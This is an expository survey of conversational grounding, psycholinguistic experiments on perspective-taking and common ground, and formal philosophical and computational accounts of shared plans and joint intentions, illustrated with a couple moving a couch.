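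After Ben's question, a computer in Ann's position would record that the unit was still open and that it needed to make a repair. After "Oh, right" it could close the unit and rely on what it had said. An unfinished unit must still make its discourse entities available. If Ben had asked "Is that the oak one?", he would have been referring to a desk that the two of them hadn't yet grounded.

Traum also disagrees with Clark and Schaefer about which utterances need an acknowledgement. Clark and Schaefer hold that every utterance does, even an "uh huh", though a moment of continued attention may be enough. Traum hypothesizes that an utterance needs none if it only responds to an earlier one. The two views are difficult to tell apart by observation, because if Ben says "uh huh" and Ann keeps talking, she may be giving him weak evidence that she understood it or just continuing what she was saying.

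### How much is enough?

The grounding criterion requires understanding that is sufficient for current purposes, but does not specify how much that is. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this the criterion problem. Someone who needs to find your house will want to be sure of the address, but someone making small talk at a party will not check most of what they hear. Two people may set different standards in the same conversation, as when a parent keeps checking that a child has understood instructions the child thinks are clear. Listeners also pretend to understand. If Ann speaks as though her description were obviously adequate, Ben may say "right" to avoid seeming rude or slow, and hope that her meaning becomes clear later.

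The criterion risks explaining too much. If two people stop after one "okay", one can say that it was enough for their purposes, and if they go on for six turns, one can say that it wasn't. Clark and Schaefer treat how much evidence people need as a question for research, and the model does make some predictions in advance, for example that people will divide difficult material into smaller pieces, as they did with addresses. But it doesn't predict how many pieces an address needs, or how uncertain Ann has to be before she asks Ben to repeat it.

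Speakers can also meet the criterion without understanding each other. Ben's agreement about the couch satisfied both him and Ann, though they had different couches in mind. If he had offered stronger evidence, such as "The purple one will look good in there", Ann would have discovered the mistake.

Another objection is that the model conflates understanding with agreement. Clark and Schaefer say that when the listener accepts "She's leaving", the two people mutually believe that he has understood that the speaker believes Connie is leaving. They also say that the pair have added what the speaker meant to their common ground. If the listener understands the remark but thinks it is false, only the first has happened. Stalnaker says that a successful assertion makes two changes. Grounding secures the one that comes from noticing and understanding what somebody has said, but the other depends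 on whether the listener goes along with it.

This objection applies to the 1989 wording more than to Clark's later work. Clark and Krych distinguish four things a speaker has to get a listener to do: attend, identify the words, understand what the speaker means by them, and consider responding as the speaker wants. Traum likewise extended his account to include simple acceptances that express agreement as well as understanding.

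People in conversation can't always tell understanding from agreement, since the same words often signal both. Repeating what somebody has said, for example, can be a sign of either. In the figure-matching experiment, directors sometimes checked again after a matcher had said "okay", apparently because they couldn't tell whether she had merely followed the description or had also found the card and put it in place. Similarly, if Ann says "Let's put the couch in the study" and Ben says "okay" without looking up from his phone, he may have agreed to the plan or only heard it.

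## Do people keep track of what their partner knows?

The effort of grounding is worthwhile only if Ann and Ben later use what they have established. Clark and Stalnaker both assume that Ann chooses her words to suit the information she and Ben share, and that Ben relies on the same information to work out what she means. Since the 1990s, psychologists have disagreed about whether people do this while they are talking, and how quickly.

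*Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the disagreement with an example. A visitor called Jill sits down across your desk and asks to see "this book". A book about slugs lies between you, and a book about spiders is behind your monitor, where Jill can't see it. If you search only your common ground with Jill, the slug book is the only candidate. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thinks that people often consider whatever fits from their own point of view. You might then think of the spider book, and rule it out when you remember that Jill can't see it. He calls this an egocentric heuristic, meaning one that starts from oneself.

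You would probably hand Jill the slug book under either theory. The theories differ mainly about what happens in the second or so before you reach for it, so much of the evidence comes from eye-tracking cameras. People usually look at an object just before they reach for it, so a glance at the spider book would suggest that you had considered it.

### Objects that the speaker can't see

Keysar's team put an upright grid of 16 slots on a table, with a participant on one side and a "director" on the other. The director told the participant how to rearrange the objects in the grid. The director was a research assistant following a script, but participants thought he was another volunteer. Some slots were blocked on the director's side, so only the participant could see into them. Participants knew this and had sat in the director's seat for a practice round.

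One grid held three candles, but the director could see only two of them. When he asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of those two, but the participant could also see an even smaller one in a blocked slot. In half the trials, the experimenters put something irrelevant in the blocked slot instead, such as a toy monkey.

Twenty people took part. The team then repeated the experiment with 40 people who put the objects into the blocked slots themselves, in case the first group had lost track of what the director could see.

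| | Experiment 1, hidden object fits the description | Experiment 1, hidden object is irrelevant | Experiment 2, hidden object fits the description | Experiment 2, hidden object is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average looks at the hidden object per trial | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Average time spent looking at it | 420 ms | 178 ms | 452 ms | 106 ms |
| Median time to settle on the right object | 2,767 ms | 2,067 ms | 3,300 ms | 2,600 ms |
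| Trials in which the participant reached for the hidden object | 23% | none | 20% | one trial |

A competing object hidden from the director slowed people by about 0.7 seconds, and in roughly a fifth of trials they reached for it, even though the director couldn't have meant it. In the second experiment, they had hidden the object themselves shortly before.

These participants took some account of the director's view. In the five seconds before the critical instruction in the second experiment, they looked at shared objects more than three times as often as at hidden ones. Keysar and colleagues accept that their results fit two theories. Mutual knowledge might play no part until people need to correct a mistake, or it might make them less likely to consider hidden objects but not prevent it.

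In a later study, *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), participants hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a bag so that the director didn't know what was inside. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and want.) The director then asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette that they could both see. About 71% of participants tried to move the bag instead at least once in four such instructions. People made this mistake even when they believed that the director had a false idea of what the bag contained. The results suggest that adults who know what someone else believes don't reliably use that knowledge to understand what that person says.

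The task is harder than it looks, though. The hidden candle was the smallest of the three, so it fitted the director's words better than the one he meant. The roll of tape was probably a better match for "the tape" than a cassette was. An experiment like this tests whether common ground can outweigh a better match, and common ground might have an effect from the first moment without being strong enough to do that.

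Culture seems to affect how well people recover. Keysar's lab has published two comparisons of Chinese and American participants. In the first, from 2007, most of the Americans made at least one egocentric mistake and hardly any of the Chinese did. The second, from 2013, tracked eye movements and found that hidden objects distracted both groups equally at first, but the Chinese participants corrected themselves sooner. This fits Keysar's theory rather well, since he thinks that what people learn is how to correct themselves.

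### Evidence of earlier use

Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, removed the hidden object's advantage by making it identical to the shared one. Listeners followed a speaker's instructions to place coloured shapes on a board, which also held a secret shape that only the listener knew about. If the speaker asked them to put something on "the red one" and both the secret shape and a shared shape were red, the two fitted equally well. The secret shape still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared one.

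Another test uses the adjective "big." Suppose a display holds a big duck, a small duck and a big box, along with a small box that the speaker can't see. A speaker who wants the big box has no reason to call it big, because it is the only box they can see. Daphna Heller, Daniel Grodner and Michael Tanenhaus found in 2008 that listeners shown such a display began to look at the big duck after hearing "the big," before they heard the noun. They apparently took account of what the speaker could see as they interpreted the word.

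Sarah Brown-Schmidt, Christine Gunlogson and Tanenhaus studied questions in the same year. People usually ask about things they don't know, so listeners should expect a question to concern something only they know. In the experiment, two people worked with pictures of animals, some of which only one of them could see. When one asked something like "What's above the cow with shoes?", the other quickly looked towards the cow whose neighbour the questioner couldn't see. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners simply learn to favour shared objects, because here they favoured private ones. Pure egocentrism doesn't easily explain the result either, since the listener could see shared and private objects equally well.

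Dale Barr, who worked on the grid experiments, has the best reply. In 2008 he asked listeners to find a bucket in a display that also held a buckle. Because the two words begin alike, people tend to glance at the buckle before they have heard the whole word. Before the speaker named anything, Barr's listeners looked more at objects they both could see. But once the word began, a buckle that only the listener could see was as distracting as one they could both see. Barr concluded that people use common ground to anticipate what a speaker will mention, but not to recognise the words themselves. The adjective experiment doesn't really contradict this, because knowing what the speaker can see may affect how people interpret "big" without affecting how they recognise the sounds of "bucket".

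Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson proposed in 2016 that listeners use both views at once and give each a weight. If w is the weight on common ground, the probability that a listener gives to an object x is

P(x) = w × P_shared(x) + (1 − w) × P_own(x)

where P_shared is how likely x would be if the listener considered only shared objects, and P_own is how likely it would be from the listener's own view. The table applies the formula to the two main experiments with made-up probabilities and w = 0.4.

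| Object | P_shared | P_own | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar's smallest candle (hidden) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Keysar's intended candle (shared) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Hanna's secret red shape (hidden) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Hanna's intended red shape (shared) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

With the same weight in both cases, the model puts the hidden candle slightly ahead and the secret shape well behind, which matches what happened. Keysar's participants on average looked at the hidden object first, and Hanna's preferred the shared one. So the two sets of results, which each side has used against the other, may not conflict. The model is less impressive if researchers choose a new weight for every experiment. It also has trouble explaining Barr's buckle, which it predicts would be less distracting when the speaker couldn't see it.

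### Speakers in a hurry

The same dispute applies to speakers, who might plan their words with the listener in mind or plan for themselves and adjust afterwards. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, had speakers describe a figure on a screen so that a listener could recognise it. The speaker also saw a second figure beside it, such as a larger circle next to a smaller one. When the speaker believed that the listener could see both, "the small circle" was a sensible description. When only the speaker could see the second figure, a listener hearing "small" would have nothing to compare the circle with.

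Speakers who could take their time compared a figure with a second one more often when they thought the listener could see the second one. When they had to start quickly, they made the comparison about equally often either way. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan without regard to common ground and then check the plan against it, and that a deadline leaves no time for the check.

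This is reasonable evidence that speakers need time to take account of a listener, but weaker evidence about the order in which they use different kinds of information. A deadline would produce the same result if speakers drew on several kinds of information from the start and knowledge of the listener took the longest to become available. Speakers in a hurry also had little reason to avoid the mistake, because a needless "small" rarely stops a listener from recognising a circle.

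### What happens when someone drops an agreed name

In the figure-matching experiment, pairs settled on names such as "the ice skater". Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) called this kind of temporary agreement between two people about how to see an object a conceptual pact. They found that people in different conversations chose the same term for the same ordinary object only about 10% of the time, though people within a conversation soon came to use the same one.

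Brennan and Clark tested whether such names are specific to the pair by having speakers talk about a shoe in a set with other shoes, which called for a more specific name such as "the loafer". Once the other shoes were removed, "the shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept saying "the loafer" to the same partner. They were more likely to go back to "the shoe" with a new partner. This difference between partners is stronger evidence than the repetition, since people often use more specific names than they need.

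Listeners also have expectations about names. In Metzing and Brennan's *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), a speaker and a listener repeatedly referred to an object by a name such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a newcomer asked for the object, using the old name or a new one.

| | "The shiny cylinder" | "The silver pipe" |
|---|---|---|
| Original speaker | fast | slowest |
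| New speaker | equally fast | faster than with the original speaker |

If Ben has called a bureau "the monstrosity" all week and now asks Ann to move "the bureau", she may well look for a different piece of furniture. She has no agreement with a removal man about what to call it, so she has no reason to do this when he says "the bureau". That is the natural explanation of the right-hand column. The left-hand column is harder for the theory of pacts to explain, because the old name worked equally well from a newcomer who had no part in the agreement.

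Later studies suggest that this is partly a matter of timing. In a 2015 meta-analysis of the eye-tracking studies, Edmundo Kronmüller and Barr found that an old name helps listeners no matter who uses it, that it helps more when it comes from the original speaker, and that a new name causes less trouble when it comes from a new speaker. The three effects appear at different times after the word. In *The positive side of a negative reference* (2017), listeners had to choose an object after instructions such as "not the jellyfish" from one of two speakers. At first they relied only on the words, and who was speaking made a difference only after about a second.

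Brown-Schmidt found in 2009 that listeners treated an agreed name as specific to the partner they had agreed it with in live conversation, but not when they heard recordings, and suggested that real interaction brings out the effect. Barr argues against such explanations in *Visual world studies of conversational perspective taking*, where he again argues that common ground has its strong effect on what listeners anticipate. A second is a long time in speech, so if Barr is right, listeners will often have understood a word before the speaker's identity affects how they interpret it.

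### The partner as a reminder

Keysar argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) that the results of many experiments on shared knowledge had a simpler explanation, such as the speaker's practice at describing the same thing. He said that to show an effect of common ground, an experiment must keep the information the same and vary only whether it is shared. Changing partners does this, since the speaker knows just as much with the new partner.

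William Horton and Richard Gerrig explain partner effects without assuming that people think about what their partner knows. On their account, ordinary memory explains most of what theorists had attributed to a record of common ground, because a partner acts as a memory cue. People associate information with whoever was there when they learned or discussed it, and seeing or hearing that person later makes it come to mind more easily. Someone on the phone to an old friend can mention "Beth" without checking whether the friend knows which Beth, because the friend's voice has already brought shared acquaintances to mind.

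Their 2005 experiment tested one consequence. Speakers arranged picture cards with two partners in turn and later described cards to each of them. Some speakers had seen all the cards of one kind with one partner and all the cards of another kind with the other. The rest had seen a few cards of every kind with each partner. Dividing the cards by kind makes it easier to remember who saw what, and speakers in that group adapted their descriptions better to each partner. If people kept an accurate list of what each partner knew, the way the cards were divided should have mattered much less.

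Horton also tested the idea in a task with almost no communication. According to a University of Edinburgh course page on common ground, people named a picture more easily when they were with a partner they associated with the word, such as one partner with "banjo" and another with "robin". The effect also held for whole categories, such as instruments with one partner and birds with the other. Speakers don't need a model of the partner's mind for this task, because the partner's knowledge makes no difference to naming a banjo.

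The same page reports an experiment by Horton and Daniel Spieler (2007) with younger and older speakers. Younger speakers gave shorter descriptions to a familiar partner than to a stranger and started them sooner, but older speakers showed no such difference. Horton and Spieler attributed this to older people's difficulty retrieving memories about particular partners. But the finding doesn't show which theory is right, because someone with a detailed model of a partner's mind also has to remember what is in it.

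In 2006, Melissa Duff and colleagues reported on patients with amnesia who could hardly form new conscious memories because of damage to the hippocampus. Over repeated rounds with a familiar partner, these patients still shortened their names for abstract figures at about the normal rate. So people can settle on names together without being able to recall doing so. A later study by Duff's group found that such patients used "the" less consistently for these figures, which suggests that conscious memory does matter for marking something as already shared.

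Other results are difficult to explain by association alone. In three experiments, a speaker and two partners learned names for pictures of monsters together, with one partner sometimes paying little attention. When the speakers later described the monsters to each partner separately, they treated the names as shared only with partners who had been attentive. The inattentive partner had been in the room the whole time, so their presence should also have brought the names to mind, though people may form weaker associations with someone who isn't paying attention. The questions about cows are even harder to explain by association. If a partner's presence brings shared information to mind, listeners should have looked towards shared objects, but they looked towards unshared ones.

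Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod offer a still simpler account. Piwek (2006), in *Perspectives on dialogue*, summarises their view that people in conversation come to use the same words and grammar through automatic imitation, which leads them to think about the situation in the same way. On this view, they reason about each other's beliefs only when less demanding ways of repairing a misunderstanding have failed. Imitation probably explains much of why partners converge, but not why people change what they call something when they get a new partner, since the word they have just been using should still be easy to recall.

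Rubio-Fernandez and Harris (2026), in *Common ground: Between formal pragmatics and psycholinguistics*, argue that people manage background information in several ways, and that which are available and efficient depends on the situation, the kind of information and the effort required. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. It will be easier to test once someone specifies in advance when people will use each mechanism.

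### From the grid to ordinary talk

Most of these experiments study how someone follows instructions about objects on a table. Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in *Tracking minds in communication*, point out that this setup is odd in several ways. The director, who gives the instructions, reads from a script that the experimenters wrote to be ambiguous. Ordinary participants in the director's place tend to add details that prevent confusion, such as where in the grid the object is. A listener who trusts the speaker to do this has less need to be careful, so an egocentric habit may do little harm outside the laboratory.

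The grid also equates what people can't see with what they don't know. In ordinary life, Ben can talk about the couch while it is still in the shop, so Ann would be wrong to consider only the furniture in the room. Unlike the grid's participants, real partners also seldom start with a complete account of what the other knows, and they have to work it out as they go, often from the other's choice of words. Someone who asks for "the Dalmatian" instead of "the dog" probably knows that there is another dog nearby. In the version of the story with two couches, Ann could have saved them both some trouble by saying "the green couch", because Ben would have wondered why she mentioned the colour.

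People may not need to think about the director's mind to do well in the task. Rubio-Fernandez (2017) argued that they can succeed through selective attention, by ignoring the blocked slots. Other researchers replaced the director with a camera and got much the same performance. So doing well doesn't prove that someone is reasoning about another person's knowledge, and Keysar's errors may partly reflect trouble ignoring a conspicuous object. At best the task tests whether a participant knows what the director can see, which is the lowest level of mutual belief.

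The choice of measure also matters. Bovet, Knutsen and Fossard (2023), in *Direct and indirect measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, reviewed studies of matching tasks and separated direct measures, which examine how people refer to a thing, from indirect ones, such as how much they say. They recommend using both, because the two may reflect different mental processes. Eye movements can also be ambiguous, because a glance at a candle the director can't see may mean that the person thought the director wanted it, or only that they noticed it.

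Conversation also gives people far more information than a grid does. Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy, in *Discourse and Dialogue*, describe the end of a research meeting with a dozen people. Herb says "ok now, next week" and catches Susan's eye. Susan says "Ok, I will," and Herb says "right". Everyone in the room understands that she will give the next presentation. The exchange depends on habits that the group built over many meetings, and an experimenter could not recreate them in an hour with two strangers.

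A long history together doesn't always help people keep track of what their partner knows. Kenneth Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues compared people who followed directions from a friend with people who followed directions from a stranger. Those listening to a friend were more likely to look at, and reach for, an object that only they could see. The researchers think that closeness leads people to overestimate how well they communicate. If so, Ann and Ben may be more likely than strangers to mix up their two couches.

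## What makes a plan shared between two agents?

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on which couch they mean, and each wants it in the study by Friday night. They might still have no plan to move it together, because each might be hoping to surprise the other by moving it alone. In the 1970s, when computer scientists began to model how people use conversation to carry out plans, they mostly described the plans of individuals.

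### Speaking as a step in one person's plan

Philosophers call actions that people perform by speaking, such as requesting and promising, speech acts. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, proposed that people plan speech acts the way they plan physical actions. They borrowed a notation from earlier planning programs, in which an operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it, and its effects, which are true afterwards. If Ann moves from the bedroom to the study, the precondition is that she is in the bedroom and the effect is that she is in the study.

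Two operators describe what happens when a speaker successfully tells a hearer that a proposition p is true.

| Operator | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM | The speaker believes p. | The hearer believes that the speaker believes p. |
| CONVINCE | The hearer believes that the speaker believes p. | The hearer believes p. |

A planner works backwards from a goal. If Ann wants Ben to believe that the couch fits, she looks for an operator with that effect and finds CONVINCE. Its precondition is that Ben believes that Ann believes the couch fits, and INFORM has that effect. INFORM has two preconditions, that the speaker believes what she is saying and that she wants to perform the act. Ann has measured the couch and believes that it fits, so she can begin by telling him.

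Because the operators are separate, Ann can inform Ben without convincing him. Cohen and Perrault admit that CONVINCE is too simple. It lets Ben come to believe something just by learning that Ann believes it, whatever her reasons. It even allows a liar to come to believe his own lie because the hearer now believes it. Their treatment of requests has a similar weakness. Ann makes Ben believe that she wants him to call the shop, and another operator turns this belief directly into his wanting to call, although people don't always want to do what they are asked.

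In 1980 James Allen and Perrault described a hearer who reasons from an utterance back to the speaker's goal and plan, and then supplies whatever the plan lacks. In Cohen's later example, a customer asks a butcher, "Where are the steaks you advertised?" The butcher can sensibly reply "How many do you want?" because he has worked out that the customer wants steaks and won't be able to get them without help.

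Grosz and Sidner (1988), in *Plans for Discourse*, objected that in all this work one participant has the goals and the other only works out what they are and helps. That may describe an exchange in a butcher's shop, but Ann and Ben are deciding together what to do with their couch. The approach also led theorists to write that a speaker intends a hearer to intend something, whereas Grosz and Sidner side with philosophers who hold that people can intend only their own actions. Ann can want Ben to call the shop, and ask him to, but only Ben can intend to make that call.

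### Why two plans don't add up to one

Grosz and Sidner argue that a shared plan is not just a combination of individual plans. They imagine two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, who decide to build a tower together. If they were simply combining individual plans, the first child would be planning a blue tower with empty spaces for the green blocks, and the second a green tower with empty spaces for the blue blocks. Neither child has such a plan, and neither could know where to leave the spaces without already having planned the whole tower with the other.

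Two individual plans don't make a shared one, even if the children also mutually believe that they have them. The philosopher John Searle argued for this in 1990 with an example. The graduates of a business school have all learned Adam Smith's theory that people benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to get rich, intending to help humanity that way, and they all mutually believe that the others intend the same, but they aren't doing anything together. If they had instead made a pact on graduation day to help humanity by each getting rich, they would be cooperating, even if they then behaved in exactly the same way.

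Searle concluded that acting together involves a special kind of intention, which he called a we-intention. Each person has it in their own mind, but its content is that *we* are doing something, and each person's intention to do their own part derives from it. A violinist in an orchestra intends "we are playing the symphony" and therefore intends to play the violin part. This describes the difference between the two groups of graduates well, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should build. Computer scientists working on shared plans wanted to produce cooperation from the same kinds of beliefs and intentions that people have when they act alone.

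### The six clauses of a SharedPlan

Grosz and Sidner started from Martha Pollack's account of an individual plan. On that account, a person who plans to do A believes that she can perform certain actions and that performing them will amount to doing A. She also intends to perform them, and to do A by performing them. Grosz and Sidner extended this account to two people by making the beliefs mutual and dividing the actions between them. The table applies the resulting definition to their example of lifting a piano, with Ann at the keyboard end and Ben at the foot.

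| Clause | Two people have a SharedPlan to do A if | Lifting the piano |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | they mutually believe that each can perform his or her own actions | Ann can lift the keyboard end, and Ben can lift the foot. |
| 2 | they mutually believe that these actions together amount to doing A | Lifting both ends at once lifts the piano. |
| 3 | they mutually believe that each intends to perform his or her own actions | Ann intends to lift her end, and Ben intends to lift his. |
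| 4 | they mutually believe that each intends to do A by performing those actions | Each intends to lift the piano by lifting one end. |
| 5 | each really does intend to perform his or her own actions | as in clause 3 |
| 6 | each really does intend to do A by performing them | as in clause 4 |

Ann can intend to lift a whole piano by lifting one end only because she and Ben mutually believe that he will lift the other end at the same time. Clause 2 requires this mutual belief, and its content depends on the type of action. Two people setting a table can put out the plates and the silverware in any order, as long as they finish in time. A third type of joint action requires one person's step to come before the other's. In a fourth type, two people make the plan and only one acts, as when a computer user asks an operator to mount a magnetic tape.

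Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that communication doesn't depend on mutual belief, since people rarely have identical beliefs. Grosz and Sidner reply that joint action does depend on it, because without it people can't act together with any assurance. Their argument is most convincing when a mistake would have serious consequences. Two people lifting a piano each need to be sure that the other will lift, but two people setting a table can manage with a good guess about what the other is doing.

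A more serious problem is that Searle's first group of graduates seems to satisfy all six clauses of the definition without cooperating. Each graduate intends to help humanity by getting rich. They can also mutually believe that they all have this intention, that each is able to get rich, and that humanity benefits if they all do.

### Intending that a partner succeeds

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, found three faults in the original definition, which they had begun to revise in 1993. The definition assumed that every joint action divides directly into individual actions. It gave too little account of people who don't yet know how they will achieve their goal. It also didn't adequately commit the partners to each other's success, a commitment the graduates lack.

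Their solution is to distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. They write the first as Int.To and the second as Int.Th, so when Ben is going to fetch the couch, the plan includes roughly the following:

- Int.To(Ben, fetch the couch)
- Int.Th(Ann, Ben is able to fetch the couch)

Grosz and Kraus illustrate the difference with Kate and Dan, who are making dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she has to work out how, perhaps by phoning her mother for a recipe. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. She doesn't have to think about how to make one, but she can't knowingly adopt an intention that would get in his way. If they own only one lasagna pan, she can't decide to use it for spinach squares.

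The definition requires Kate to support both the dinner and Dan's particular part in it. If she intended only that the two of them make dinner, she might take the pan and reason that Dan could always make spaghetti.

Intending that a partner succeeds also leads people to help. If Kate thinks Dan may not finish because he has to collect his child, she will consider collecting the child herself. Dan might chop an extra onion for Kate while chopping his own. In Grosz and Kraus's rule for partners, a person considers helping when it would reduce the total burden of the group's activity on the helper. They acknowledge that a more charitable rule would also count the burden on the other partners.

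Lochbaum, in *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure*, gives a shorter version of the revised definition. Leaving out some formal details, a group has a full SharedPlan for an action when it meets these conditions:

1. **Commitment.** They mutually believe that every member intends that the group perform the action.
2. **Recipe.** They mutually believe that a particular set of steps is a way to do it.
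3. **Individual steps.** For each step that one person will take, that person intends to take it, believes that he or she can, and has a full plan for it. The group mutually believes that the person can do it and has such a plan, and the others intend that the person succeed.
4. **Joint steps.** For each step that several people will take together, those people have a full SharedPlan for it. The others again mutually believe this and intend that they succeed.

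The last condition makes the definition recursive. Kate and Dan's plan for dinner contains a smaller SharedPlan for dessert, which might contain another for the icing. The recursion ends in actions that one person can perform directly.

Nobody has to know the whole plan. Dan has to believe that Kate has a workable recipe for the appetizer, but he doesn't need to know the recipe. This saves a lot of talking but carries some risk. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna calls for mushrooms, she may use them all in her mushroom puffs and spoil his part of the meal. Grosz and Kraus leave designers to decide how much partners should tell each other, based on how much harm such a conflict would do.

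The revised definition also distinguishes partners from people they hire. In one version, Dan gets Tony to make the noodles in return for an evening's child care. Dan intends that Tony succeed with the noodles, but Tony need not care whether anyone eats dinner.

The graduates who made no pact no longer count as sharing a plan, at least if they are ordinary rivals, because a rival doesn't intend that the others get rich. The weak point is that Grosz and Kraus don't define intending-that. They give rules about what follows from it and say that a full account would need another paper. They also require people to believe that they will succeed at what they intend to do, and admit that this is too strong.

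### Ann and Ben move a couch

Partners usually start with a partial SharedPlan, a plan with gaps. They may lack some of the steps, a detailed plan for a step, or someone to do it. If they don't have a complete recipe, they must still have a full plan for finding one. The table follows Ann and Ben from Monday to Friday.

| What has happened | Commitment | Recipe | Individual steps | Joint step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
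| Each privately wants the couch in the study. | no | no | no | no |
| They agree to move it on Friday, and to sit down after dinner and work out how. | yes | They have a way of finding one. | no | no |
| They agree that Ben will borrow a van and fetch the couch, Ann will clear the study, and they will carry it upstairs together. | yes | yes | Both intend to do their parts, but Ben hasn't asked for the van. | They intend to do it but haven't planned it. |
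| Ben gets the van, Ann finds somewhere to put the boxes, and each tells the other. | yes | yes | yes | They still haven't planned it. |
| At the foot of the stairs, they settle who takes which end and which way to turn on the landing. | yes | yes | yes | yes |

They have a partial SharedPlan from the second row onwards, provided they both know how they will work out the details. They have a full one only in the last row, when the van is empty and the study is clear. Grosz and Kraus think groups seldom complete a plan before carrying out some of it. In the fourth row, Ann doesn't have to know whose van it is.

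Ben also has to know what he is fetching. Lochbaum points out in *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* that people can't perform an action unless they can identify the things involved, and that the action determines what they need to know about them. Visiting John requires recognising his house, while posting him a letter requires knowing his address. In the version of the story with two couches, Ann and Ben could work through the whole table, each believing that they mutually believed in one recipe, until Ben arrived with the purple couch.

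### When one partner finds out first

Suppose Ann measures the landing on Thursday and finds that the couch won't fit past it. Most people would say she should tell Ben. Cohen and Hector Levesque's account of joint goals, from around 1990, explains why.

Their account relies on the idea of a weak goal. Ann has a weak goal of getting the couch into the study if one of these is true:

- She wants it there, and doesn't believe that it is there already, that it never will be, or that the reason for moving it has gone.
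- She does believe one of those things, and has the goal that she and Ben mutually believe it.

Ann and Ben have a joint persistent goal of getting the couch into the study if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that it isn't there yet.
2. They mutually believe that they both want it to be there eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that it is there, that it never will be, or that the reason for moving it has gone, they go on mutually believing that each of them has at least a weak goal of getting it there.

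Ann's discovery then leads to a goal of telling Ben in the following way.

1. Ann believes that the couch can't get into the study. Ben doesn't, so they don't mutually believe it.
2. By the third condition, they still mutually believe that each of them has a weak goal. In particular, Ann believes that she has one.
3. Cohen and Levesque assume that people are right about their own goals, so Ann does have one.
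4. It can't be the ordinary kind, in which she is still trying to get the couch into the study, because she thinks that is impossible.
5. So she has the goal that she and Ben mutually believe that the couch won't go in.
6. The same reasoning applies at every later moment until they do mutually believe it, so she keeps this goal until then.

The derivation works equally well if Ben's brother has already moved the couch into the study as a favour and only Ann knows. She can't still be trying to get it there, so her goal must be to let Ben know that it is there, which she would normally do by just telling him.

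The complaint that Cohen and Levesque put the conclusion into the definition of a weak goal is partly true, but they had a reason for doing so. If each partner had to keep working until both believed the job was over, Ann would have to keep trying to do something she knew was impossible. If each could stop on learning that the job was over, without telling the other, Ben might be left waiting on the pavement with a couch. The weak goal lets Ann stop trying to move the couch but still requires her to try to let Ben know.

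The requirement of mutual belief is harder to defend. Strictly speaking, Ann can't reach mutual belief by text, just as the generals in the coordinated attack problem could never reach it by messenger. If she followed the requirement literally, she would keep texting until she decided that mutual belief was impossible. In practice she will stop when Ben replies "Oh no", because she then believes that they mutually believe what she texted him.

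### Bratman's meshing plans

In the early 1990s, the philosopher Michael Bratman also explained shared intention in terms of individual intentions. On his account, Ann and Ben share an intention to paint the flat if each intends that they paint it, and intends that they do so because of both their intentions and in a way that fits both their detailed plans. All of this must be common knowledge between them.

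Bratman says that two agents' plans mesh when both plans can be carried out together. If Ann intends that they paint the flat red all over and Ben intends that they paint it blue, and neither will give way, they have no shared intention, even though both want to paint the flat together. Their plans don't have to be identical. If Ann cares only about the colour and Ben only about the price, a cheap red paint will satisfy both.

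The condition that the result come about because of both people's intentions excludes some cases of coercion. A gangster might intend that he and his victim go to New York, and plan to take the victim there in the boot of his car. Even if the victim was already planning to go, they don't share an intention to go, because the gangster doesn't intend the victim's own intention to play a part in getting them there.

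Bratman distinguishes a shared intention from full cooperation, which also requires the partners to respond to each other and to be willing to help. Two singers might each intend that they sing a duet, though neither would help if the other lost her place. They are singing together intentionally, but they aren't cooperating in his sense. Grosz and Kraus set out to show that agents that follow their definition have the three features he requires: responsiveness to each other, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. They add that their agents can have these features before they finish planning, and that joint goals of Cohen and Levesque's kind don't guarantee that agents' plans will mesh or that they will help each other.

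### When one party quits

The accounts differ most clearly when one agent abandons the plan. Suppose Ben loses interest in the couch on Wednesday and says nothing, even though it still fits and they still need somewhere to sit in the study.

| Account | What the partners must mutually believe | What follows if Ben quietly loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Nothing further, although each takes the other to be cooperating. | Ann still has her we-intention, but she is now wrong that there is a "we". |
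| Grosz and Kraus | A recipe, who will do what and that they can do it, and that each intends that the other succeed. | The SharedPlan no longer exists, though Ann believes that it does. Ben has no reason within the theory to tell her. |
| Cohen and Levesque | That the goal is still open, that both want it, and that each has at least a weak goal until they mutually believe that it is over. | Ben has done something that the joint goal doesn't allow. |
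| Bratman | Each other's intentions, including the intention to act on plans that mesh. | The shared intention ends. If Ben has wronged Ann, it is because he led her to rely on him. |

In Grosz and Kraus's theory, people tell each other things because they intend that the group succeed and see that telling would help. This explanation works well while Ben is committed, and it handles Ann's discovery about the landing about as well as Cohen and Levesque's account does. But once Ben stops intending that the move succeed, he also loses his motive for telling Ann.

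Cohen and Levesque's account is much closer to what Ann would expect. Losing interest doesn't release Ben from the goal, unless his interest was part of the agreed reason for moving the couch. But the third condition of a joint persistent goal is about what will happen. Read literally, it implies that if Ben silently drops out on Wednesday, the condition was false on Monday and they never had a joint goal. It is more natural to say that they had one and Ben let her down.

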